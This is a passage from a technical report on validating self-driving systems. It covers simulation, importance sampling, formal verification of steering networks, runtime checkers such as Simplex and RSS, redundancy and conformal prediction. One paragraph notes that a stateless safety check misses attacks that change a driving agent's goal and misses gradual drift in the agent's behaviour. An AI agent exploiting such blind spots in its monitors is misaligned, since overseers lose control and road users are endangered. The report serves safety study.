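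NVIDIA made a less direct comparison. It ran four driving models in 501 scenes, once with OmniDreams and once with its reconstruction-based simulator, NuRec, and the models ranked in the same order in both. This is modest evidence, partly because three of the four were the same model with four, two or one cameras, which made their order easy to predict. The fourth was built from OmniDreams itself, which might have given it an advantage in OmniDreams, but it also came first in NuRec. The test compared OmniDreams with another simulator rather than with real driving. It also counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path, although generated worlds are most useful beyond that distance, where NuRec's images deteriorate.

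Developers can also use matching rankings to identify the better model, but not to determine whether the best one is safe. For that, engineers need to know whether failures in the simulator also happen in reality, and whether real failures reappear in the simulator. *D6.3 Lessons learned and policy recommendations* (Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues, 2025) explains that the UN's test method for automated vehicles requires independent validation of virtual tests.

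### From failures found to failure rates

A search for failures deliberately picks difficult scenes, so the share of runs that fail is not the share of real encounters that would. Importance sampling can convert one into the other if engineers know how common the scenes are. They test dangerous scenes more often than they occur, then give each failure less weight to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σᵢ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

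N is the number of runs. F(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails in scene xᵢ and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the scene on the road, and q is its probability in the test.

Suppose one in 1,000 pedestrians who step out from behind vans does so dangerously close to the car. The car hits a fifth of these and none of the others, so the true collision rate is one in 5,000. In 10,000 ordinary runs, engineers would expect two collisions and might easily see none or four. If they instead make half of the runs dangerous, they can expect about 1,000 collisions. They give each collision a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 1,000 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. The typical error falls from about 71% of the true rate to about 3%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 10%, which is 500 times the true rate.

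The method depends on guessing well which scenes are dangerous. Learned models can fail in scenes that look easy, as Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner did when it headed for a warning sign. Suppose the car also hits one in 10,000 of the pedestrians who appear at a comfortable distance. The true rate is then about three in 10,000, but the 5,000 ordinary runs in the test have a 61% chance of missing this fault. If they miss it, the estimate will be about a third too low, and its small calculated error will make it look trustworthy.

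The risk estimate also depends on p, which has to come from observations of real traffic. If dangerous appearances are twice as common as engineers think, collisions will also be twice as common as estimated. Nobody has a reliable p for scenes such as a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant, so these scenes can reveal a weakness but contribute little to an estimate of risk.

### Koopman's objection

Safety engineer Philip Koopman told Axios that even the best simulators cannot cover every random hazard. He also worries about developers using generated data to design these systems: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, predicted deaths if developers both build and validate world models with simulated data.

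Waymo replied by pointing to its safety record on the road, and Waabi defended the realism of its simulator. Neither reply fully answers Koopman. Waymo's road record reflects its whole system, so it cannot show how much the simulator or the architecture contributed. A realism score covers only scenes that somebody thought to reproduce, so it does not address Koopman's concern about scenes that nobody thought to include.

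The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Urtasun thinks developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. Waymo itself wrote in 2025 that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when they drive without a human. Koopman's objection still leaves simulation useful for finding failures without injuring anyone, but it means that a long run of simulated passes cannot be treated as proof that no hazards remain.

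## Mathematical verification of a learned controller

Formal verification can cover the inputs between test scenes that simulation leaves untested. Engineers describe a set of inputs mathematically, then compute limits that the model's output cannot exceed for any input in the set. If every output within those limits is safe, the model is safe on the whole set. For neural networks, the usual technique is bound propagation, which computes the limits layer by layer from the input range and the trained weights.

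### A worked example with three neurons

Consider a network that turns the brightness of a scene, x, into a steering value, y. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. Two hidden neurons, A and B, feed one output neuron:

- A = max(0, 2x − 1)
- B = max(0, x)
- y = A − B

The simplest method passes an interval through each layer. Since x lies between 0 and 1, 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so A lies between 0 and 1. B also lies between 0 and 1. The output is lowest if A is 0 and B is 1, and highest if A is 1 and B is 0. The guaranteed range for y is therefore −1 to 1.

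The true range is only −0.5 to 0. The computed range is four times too wide because it includes combinations that cannot occur, such as A = 1 with B = 0, since A is 1 only in the brightest scene and B is 0 only in the darkest. But the computed range cannot be too narrow, because each step keeps every value that the previous layer could produce. If steering is safe between −0.6 and 0.1, this network is safe, but the interval method cannot prove it and returns "unknown".

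Engineers can tighten the range by splitting the input into four equal brightness ranges and bounding each separately, which gives a combined output range of −0.75 to 0.25. Another method, CROWN, bounds each neuron with linear functions of x. A always lies between x − 0.5 and x, and B equals x, so the output A − B lies between −0.5 and 0. This range is exact and proves the network safe. A poorer choice of lower bound, such as A ≥ 0, would give −1 to 0.

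Larger networks are usually harder to verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a verifier can keep splitting the problem until it reaches a definite answer, but the work grows exponentially in the worst case.

### Fog, night and low sun on two simulated roads

Ghalan and colleagues applied CROWN to four of the small steering networks they had trained in CARLA. Two drove on a highway and two on an urban arterial road with tighter corners. On each road, one network had trained only in clear conditions, and the other had also trained in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons. They controlled only the steering, while a conventional controller held the speed at 20 mph (32 km/h).

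The researchers had to turn "fog" into a set of images that a verifier could handle. At each of a series of positions along the road, they rendered a clear image and a degraded one from exactly the same viewpoint, then blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_degraded − x_clear)

The strength s runs from 0 to 1. A pixel whose brightness is 0.3 in the clear image and 0.7 in fog has a brightness of 0.5 when s is 0.5. The verifier then has one unknown, s, at each position instead of thousands of unknown pixels. The researchers split the range of s into 16 pieces and bounded each one.

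They had first tried a standard formula for fog. It reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's images than to the simulator's. So images that look alike to a person may be poor substitutes for one another in a safety test.

### From lane margin to steering tolerance

The verifier also needs a limit on steering error. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres to spare on each side.

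A small, constant steering error Δδ, in radians, turns a car at a rate of vΔδ/L, where v is its speed and L is the distance between its axles. After t seconds, the heading is wrong by vΔδt/L, and the car is moving sideways at v times that angle. Over T seconds, it moves sideways by:

y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

The car travels at 8.9408 m/s and has a wheelbase of 3.005 metres. With y = 0.668 metres and T = 1.85 seconds:

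Δδ = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668) / (8.9408² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians, or 0.84°

The network expresses steering as a fraction of 70°, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

The 1.85 seconds represents how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. The researchers fitted this value to the steering errors at which highway laps began to fail, then used it unchanged on the arterial road.

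At each position, they calculated how far the degraded image could move the network's steering from its output on the clear image. They averaged these differences along the road to get a "bias". They certified a network if its bias could not exceed the tolerance in either direction, even if the strength of the fog or darkness changed freely between positions.

### Results on the two roads

The researchers also drove three laps in each condition. The distances below show how far the car strayed from the lane centre at worst.

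| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | 0.40 m; certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.11 m; certified | 0.26 m; certified | 0.16 m; certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 0.59 m; not certified | 0.30 m; not certified | 0.67 m; certified |

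Ten of the twelve verdicts matched how the networks drove, and no certified network left its lane. All six highway verdicts matched, but they are weaker evidence because the researchers had fitted the 1.85-second value to that road. On the arterial road, four of six matched.

The two exceptions are the mixed-trained arterial network in fog and at night. It drove cleanly, but its bias could reach 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and −1.210 times at night. The researchers found actual sequences of strengths that produced these figures, so loose bounds do not explain them. The fog would have to thicken and thin along the road in a particularly unfavourable pattern. Each test lap used one strength throughout, and no single strength took the bias outside the tolerance.

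A certificate is also a poor indicator of how much room the car has left. The certified low-sun case used essentially all of the 0.668-metre margin, while the uncertified night case used less than half.

With ten strengths at each of the arterial road's 133 positions, engineers could find the worst combination by running the network on 133 × 10 = 1,330 stored images. This works because the bias is an average, so the worst combination consists of the worst strength at each position. Ghalan and colleagues point out that there would be 10¹³³ combinations, which nobody could drive or sample, but this exaggerates the advantage of a proof. The proof adds coverage of the strengths between those ten, in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

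### The unexplained failure in fog

In full-strength fog, the clear-trained arterial network's bias was 0.69 of the tolerance, so a check of that condition alone would have passed it. At a fog strength of 0.41, the bias was 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, its bias was 0.37 of the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times the tolerance at a strength of 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the proof found a failure between the test cases.

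But the car left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog, where the computed bias was within tolerance. The worse bias at 0.41 does not explain that failure, because the car never drove at 0.41. The calculation's verdict was correct, but the car may have failed for a different reason.

There are at least three other possible explanations. First, the tolerance assumes the car starts in the centre of its lane, but this network strayed by up to 0.42 metres even in clear conditions. At 0.69 of the tolerance, the fog could add another 0.46 metres in 1.85 seconds, for a total of 0.88 metres. Second, averaging could hide a short, serious error. In 1.85 seconds the car covers about 17 metres of a 2.3-kilometre lap, and an error of ten times the tolerance at one of the 133 positions would add only 0.075 to the relative bias. Third, once the car drifted, its camera would have captured views outside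 the verified set.

Driving the car in fog at a strength of 0.41 would test whether this intermediate fog is really dangerous. The researchers plan further closed-loop tests of such cases. The result of 1.01 is close enough to the limit to need such a test, because shortening the fitted horizon from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would lower it to 0.99.

The blended images may not correspond to real weather either. As real fog thins, nearby objects become clear sooner than distant ones, but the blend restores both at the same rate. The simulator turns on the headlights at night, so a half-strength blend combines half-strength headlights with half-strength daylight.

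All the evidence comes from simulated driving at 20 mph (about 32 km/h). The tolerance for steering error shrinks with the square of the speed, so the same formula would allow only about a tenth as much error at 100 km/h. The study usefully demonstrates a method, but it covers a small part of the driving task and networks of at most about 102,000 neurons.

### Verification of larger networks

Verifiers can handle some much larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on shared problems. Most of the image problems asked whether small changes to a picture could change the network's answer. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results:

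| Network | Size | Properties | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 52 × 52-pixel images | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 |

Parameter count is clearly not the only limit. The transformers were nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 but harder to verify, partly because their attention layers multiply computed values together, and straight-line bounds fit such products loosely. Some of the VGG16 problems were also easier than the network's size suggests, because they allowed only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign result reflects fragile networks as much as weak verifiers, because most of the properties were false and the tool found images that violated them.

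Many current driving models contain transformers, so attention is a serious obstacle to verification. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for individual early attention layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. These bounds are far from a guarantee about what a whole vision-language-action model will do.

Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved peak memory by splitting the calculation between two graphics processors, but this made the bounds much wider in deeper networks. A second method left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

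Verifiers can also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, but that benchmark excludes most cases with known counterexamples, so it is unlikely to expose a false proof. On a cruise-control benchmark, the winner proved 34 properties and disproved 16, while two other tools disproved 17, so they must have disagreed with the winner about at least one property. None of the three lost points, because the rules tolerate tiny numerical differences caused by rounding. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to supply proofs, so that a separate program can check their answers.

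### Guarantees for a whole drive

A bound on separate images, like an open-loop test, ignores how the controller's actions affect the images it receives next. To include this feedback, a verifier needs a mathematical model of the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a simulated car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32-pixel image, and another chooses how hard to brake.

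The researchers replaced the camera with a third network, which generates an image from the car's state and a few values for the surrounding conditions. They could then bound the possible images, distance estimates, braking commands, and resulting distances and speeds. They could repeat this process for the next step. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Images | Proved safe | Failure found | Unresolved | Processor time |
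|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

This is substantial progress over an earlier method, which left 3,868 grayscale cells unresolved. Nearly all the unresolved colour cells had not yet been analysed. A cell counts as a failure if any starting point in it leads to one, and some starting points may be too close or too fast for any controller to stop in time.

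Verification still takes a lot of computing time for such a simple task. The grayscale proof took the equivalent of 43 days on one graphics processor, and engineers would need a new proof after changing the network's weights. A more accurate distance estimator also took longer to verify. In about ten GPU-hours, the researchers could verify 120 cells with a simple estimator, which had an average error of 0.38 metres, but only 10 with a larger one that used attention and had an average error of 0.17 metres.

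The guarantee applies only to images from the generator, and no proof connects them to a real camera's images. On a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, the colour generator scored 0.82 against held-out simulator images. The most complete proof concerns the grayscale generator, which came from earlier work and scored only 0.45.

### Defining a pedestrian in pixels

Proving that a controller brakes for people would require defining which images contain people. The highway steering networks take colour images of 84 × 28 pixels, or 7,056 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible images. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that few such arrays of pixels make sense as pictures, and that nobody can describe which ones do.

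Defining a pedestrian as something with a head, torso, arms and legs does not solve the problem. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) observes that those parts are just as hard to define in pixels. The definition would also have to cover someone whose legs are hidden behind a van.

Ghalan and colleagues avoided this difficulty by requiring the network's steering in fog to stay close to its steering in clear conditions, a property that needs no definition of a road. But a network that ignores a pedestrian in both conditions would satisfy it. Proofs that small pixel changes don't alter a network's output have a similar weakness. They cover only images very close to one photograph, and a photograph of the same person one step to the left usually lies well outside that set.

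One alternative is to define the pedestrian through the settings of an image generator. *Generate and Verify* (2020) describes a network that turns meaningful settings into images, so a verifier can cover a continuous range of them. For example, engineers could specify an adult 15 to 25 metres away. The proof would cover only the images of pedestrians that the generator can produce.

A second trained network can also supply the definition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls this a specification network. The property becomes "if the specification network detects a pedestrian, the driving model brakes", which a verifier can express in terms of the two networks' outputs. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a related method that attaches the detecting network to the driving network's later layers, so the verifier has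 less to analyse.

If the specification network misses a pedestrian, however, the property requires nothing of the driving model, so the proof would still succeed if both networks missed the same person. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* suggests that regulators or testing bodies could provide reference networks. Someone would still have to establish how reliably those networks detect people, which would again require testing on real images. Rules about distances and speeds are much easier to write down, so it may be more practical to verify the rules of a separate checker than to prove that a camera-based model brakes for people.

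## Independent safety checks while the vehicle drives

Engineers who cannot verify a driving network can still limit what it does. The network proposes a path, and a second, simpler program checks the path before the car follows it. The checker can accept the path, alter it or start a safe stop. It has to be right about only a few things, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, so engineers can specify, review and test it in the conventional way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as restricting the learned controller's authority, not making the controller verifiable.

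### One cycle of the Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this arrangement under the name Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the monitor's inputs are the system's state and the high-performance controller's proposed action.

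Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a version for self-driving cars. Sha is one of the authors. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and there is an object in its lane 30 metres ahead. One cycle would run as follows:

1. The driving model proposes an action, such as holding 50 km/h.
2. The checker tests the action against its safety constraints. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
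3. If the action fails, the checker sends the constraints back, for example "stop within 28 metres", and the model plans again.
4. The checker tests the new plan, and the car follows it if it passes.
5. If the new plan also fails, the checker overrides the model with its own safe action, such as braking to a stop.

The car in the earlier pedestrian example needed about 22 metres to stop from this speed. That leaves 8 metres, or just over half a second, for the model to plan again. Alpamayo-1.5 took a median of 1.34 seconds per plan when it ran alone on a vehicle's computer, so the checker would have to override it.

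Bansal and colleagues prove that this cycle always produces a safe action if three assumptions hold. First, every action that passes the check must be safe. Second, the car must start in a state from which a safe action exists, and each safe action must lead to another such state. Third, the checker must operate within the conditions it was designed for. The proof is only a few lines long because the assumptions already contain most of the result. The second assumption fails, for example, if a car comes round a bend at 80 km/h and finds a stopped truck 20 metres ahead, because no safe action remains. The checker therefore has to limit the car's speed before the bend.

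### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A checker also needs a definition of "safe". Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They accept that no car can avoid every crash, since a car surrounded by traffic cannot escape a neighbour that swerves into it. Their aim is a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

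- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not assume that others will give you the right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a rate a during the response time and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

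Suppose both cars are on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The last four values are illustrative, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them.

d = 15 + 0.25 + 31²/10 − 30²/16 = 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 ≈ 55 metres

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 55 m |
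| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 66 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 77 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 111 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 119 m |

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule will never hit the car in front. Each dangerous period begins from a safe gap and ends, without a collision, when the car regains a safe gap or stops. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) builds formal models of these distance rules, with one safety theorem for cars travelling in the same direction and another for cars driving towards each other.

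The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. If the gap is 55 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 38 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot measure the front car's brakes. Assuming very strong brakes would cover more cases, but the rear car would then leave gaps too large for normal traffic.

### Where each checker gets its information

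The formula gives no protection if the vehicle ahead is missing from the checker's data. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes two things a checker needs: a "local model" of what is currently around the car, and a model of how those things move. Engineers can write the motion model as physics and traffic rules, but the local model usually comes from machine learning.

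The checker in Perception Simplex, an earlier design on which Bansal and colleagues build, finds obstacles by grouping lidar points with a conventional algorithm instead of machine learning. The algorithm is certain to detect an object at distance x if the object is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With illustrative values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, it would be certain to detect a child 0.9 metres tall at up to 40 metres, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only at up to 10 metres. With the same delay and braking as in the earlier pedestrian example, the car could stop in time for the child from about 71 km/h, but for the person lying down from only about 30 km/h.

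This checker detects obstacles but cannot identify them, and its only override is a full stop. To make it less cautious, Bansal and colleagues let it use the lane positions that the driving model detects. Safety standards normally prohibit a checker from relying on such unverified output. The new design permits it if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's outputs. However, two functions can meet this condition and still share a camera, so low sun could mislead both.

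Commercial developers publish less detail. Waymo's onboard validation layer is separate from the model that generates paths, but that model's decoder also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The layer therefore seems to get at least some of its information from the model whose paths it checks. Waymo's description does not specify whether the layer also has its own perception.

In a product brief for its Halos safety system, NVIDIA (2025) shows an end-to-end model beside a modular stack with its own perception, prediction and planning. The system uses guardrails and signals about anomalies and uncertainty to select either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says the company pairs its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks", but does not explain what makes them independent.

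Mobileye uses three subsystems. The Primary proposes a path, the Guardian judges whether it is safe, and the Fallback supplies another path if the Guardian rejects the first. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, this is the same as a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, the car follows the camera if the radar agrees with it, and otherwise follows the lidar. If each sensor is wrong in 1% of cases, independently of the others, the combination is wrong in about 0.03%. Three systems can give three different answers about the shape of a lane, so a vote does not work there, but a Guardian can still accept or reject one of them. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* reports that the company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone.

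Eslami and Yu propose placing a safety check after their driving-strategy agent. The check applies fixed limits for collision distance, acceleration, jerk, road geometry and traffic regulations, and it keeps no memory of the agent's earlier proposals. They deliberately kept it rule-based and left the design of a checker that can reason to future research.

| Design | Response to a rejected plan | Checker's information |
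|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | Full stop | Its own lidar-based detection, without machine learning |
| Waymo | Not specified | At least partly from the driving model |
| NVIDIA Halos | Fallback plan | A modular stack is available; its degree of separation is not specified |
| Mobileye | Fallback system's path | A different sensor, in Mobileye's example |
| Eslami and Yu | Revision or a cautious substitute | Fixed rules; no perception of its own |

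### Failures that defeat both systems

The benefit of a checker depends on how often it fails at the same time as the driving model. Suppose the driving model fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the checker fails 1% of the time. If the two fail independently, a dangerous failure gets through once in a million hours.

Now suppose that some failures have a cause that defeats both, such as glare that hides a pedestrian from a camera they share. If c is the share of such failures and m is the checker's miss rate for the rest, the combined rate is:

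rate = 10⁻⁴ × [c + (1 − c)m]

With c = 0.1 and m = 0.01, the rate of dangerous failures is 10⁻⁴ × (0.1 + 0.009), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. For a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, the interval between dangerous failures would fall from 100 days to about nine.

| Share of failures that defeat both | Checker misses 1% of the rest | Checker misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
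| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |

When a tenth of failures affect both the driving system and its checker, making the checker ten times better at catching the others reduces uncaught failures by only 7%. Giving the checker a different sensor might help much more.

Developers disagree about how much independence they can claim. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that directly proving a fatality rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about a billion hours of driving. They argue that redundant sensing subsystems, together with RSS, reduce this to about 100,000 hours of recorded data. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) likewise says that two separate driving systems will make a car safer and quicker to deploy.

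Bloomfield and Rushby agree that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but call it simplistic to multiply their failure rates, because some scenes are hard for every system. They cite a crash in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, and doubt that any test set would have included such a scene. They also argue that engineers can establish modest confidence in independence but cannot feasibly validate it fully. For example, with the figures above, engineers would need about 300 real failures without a miss to support a claim that the checker misses no more than 1% of the driver's failures. At one failure in 10,000 hours, collecting those would take three million hours of driving. Simulation would produce failures much faster, but only from causes that somebody had thought to simulate.

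Assumptions about independence can also determine the conclusion of a risk model. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that the failure rate of the driving policy, including its safety monitors, mattered far more than failures of perception, because the chosen parameters made it unlikely that perception and policy would fail together. A checker that relies on the driving system's own object list could make such joint failures much more common.

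Adding sensors does not help if the software combines their data badly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then repeatedly changed its classification of her between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never determined where she was going. A checker that recorded only that an object was present would not have depended on the classification.

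### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor scores how much each scene differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One common method is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Bansal and colleagues note that such methods can flag unreliable outputs but offer no firm safety guarantee, because all the networks can be wrong with high confidence at the same time.

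Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose a monitor checks one scene per second, catches 95% of dangerous unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. It would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. If a dangerous unfamiliar scene occurs once in 1,000 hours, that is about 36,000 false alarms for each such scene. Reducing false alarms to one in 100 hours would require a false-alarm rate of one in 360,000 checks, and at the higher threshold the monitor would miss more of the dangerous scenes.

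Many unfamiliar things, such as an odd-looking billboard, are harmless. NVIDIA says it is exploring models that predict how a scene will develop, to separate anomalies that call for a safe stop from those the car can ignore. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using prediction. If a vehicle that the car has been tracking suddenly vanishes, the system should treat this as a surprise and consider that something undetected, such as a white truck against clouds, may be blocking the view. It could then change lanes as a precaution.

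### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches an error margin to a model's output. It works with any model, including one that nobody can inspect. Suppose engineers have recordings of 999 pedestrians that the model did not train on. For each one, they measure the distance between the model's forecast of where the person would be in two seconds and where the person actually was. They sort the 999 errors and, for 99% coverage, take the one ranked:

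(999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990th

If that error is 1.4 metres, the next pedestrian has at least a 99% chance of being within 1.4 metres of the forecast position. A checker could then keep the car out of a circle of that radius around the forecast position. A less accurate model would need a larger circle to give the same guarantee.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information about their errors. Recordings from summer do not meet this condition for a drive in snow. Successive video frames do not meet it either, because they show nearly the same scene. A software update can also violate it, because people may move differently if the updated car passes closer to them.

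Even when the condition holds, the 99% is an average over all pedestrians. If one pedestrian in 100 runs out from behind a van and the forecast is wrong every time, the method can still achieve 99% coverage if it is right about everyone else. The method also places no circle around a pedestrian the perception software failed to detect.

Engineers can use the same method to set the threshold for an unfamiliarity monitor. They score a set of familiar scenes, and the monitor raises an alarm only when a new scene scores higher than nearly all of them. This limits the false-alarm rate on familiar scenes but not the miss rate, because the calculation uses no unfamiliar scenes. The smallest false-alarm rate it can guarantee with n recorded scenes is 1/(n + 1), so a guarantee of one in 360,000 would need 359,999 separate scenes. Engineers would still have to measure the miss rate on real unfamiliar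 scenes, and the result would apply only to similar kinds of scenes.

### The danger of stopping

A checker must also respond to the problems it detects. NVIDIA's system hands control to the driver or, in serious danger, brings the vehicle to a safe stop. An empty robotaxi has no one to hand control to, and stopping can itself cause a crash.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² because its checker has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. A human driver is following 30 metres behind at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The two cars collide at a closing speed of about 49 km/h. Under RSS the human would be responsible for following too closely, but that would not protect the people in either car. If the checker had braked at 3 m/s², the cars would have stayed at least 24 metres apart. Gentle braking can avoid a real obstacle only if the checker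 detects it early enough, which usually requires better perception.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several ways of intervening. With RSS, the car had to brake at 8 m/s², and it could not continue in the tests where an object stayed in front of it. A design with three driving channels could switch to another path, so it needed such hard braking in only one test, at speeds above 10 m/s.

In simulation, *SafetyNet* (2021) found that adding a fallback layer to a learned planner reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for one car, but a fleet of hesitant cars can obstruct other people. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews, a harm that a collision check would not detect.

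### Situations that a rule cannot judge

RSS formalises one interpretation of the duty of care. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the meaning of "careful" depends on social norms and changes as courts decide new cases. A rule check can apply the current interpretation but cannot identify situations that call for an exception. If a broken-down truck blocks a lane beside a solid line, a check that forbids crossing the line will keep the car behind the truck indefinitely. An exception for stopped trucks would need further conditions, because the truck might only be waiting at a red light.

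A manoeuvre can also be dangerous or unwise without breaking a rule. *GuardAD* (2026) tested a logic-based guard for language models that drive. The guard had fewer failures of every type than the methods it was compared with, but a substantial share of its remaining failures involved neither a broken traffic rule nor a sudden movement by another road user. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime checks consider only the next manoeuvre. Such a check might approve a collision-free detour that leaves an electric car without enough charge to reach its destination.

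The gap is wider for AI agents. Eslami and Yu expect most of the 15 threats they analyse to pass their safety check, because the resulting plan stays within physical limits even when an attacker has changed the goal. The check also has no memory, so it cannot detect a gradual change in the agent's behaviour over many trips.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's layered defences

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can assure a checker that uses no machine learning, but that its interventions may be too crude for ordinary traffic. A checker with learned perception can intervene earlier and more gently, but engineers cannot assure it to the same level. They propose using both, similar to nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third, highly assured system shuts it down if the others fail.

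In a car, a learned model would drive, a safety layer with different learned perception would check its actions, and a conventional emergency system would act as a last resort. Suppose the driving model classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The safety layer would classify the object as unknown and could change lanes early. The emergency system would also treat it as an unknown obstruction, but would act only at close range, by braking hard.

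In this design, the claim that the car is safe rests on the emergency system. The safety layer's main job is to make emergency stops rare, which is much easier to demonstrate than near-perfect safety. If the emergency system would otherwise intervene once every 20 hours and the safety layer prevents 99% of those interventions, it would intervene only once every 2,000 hours. Engineers could support the 99% figure with about 300 successes in a row, which would take about 6,000 hours of driving.

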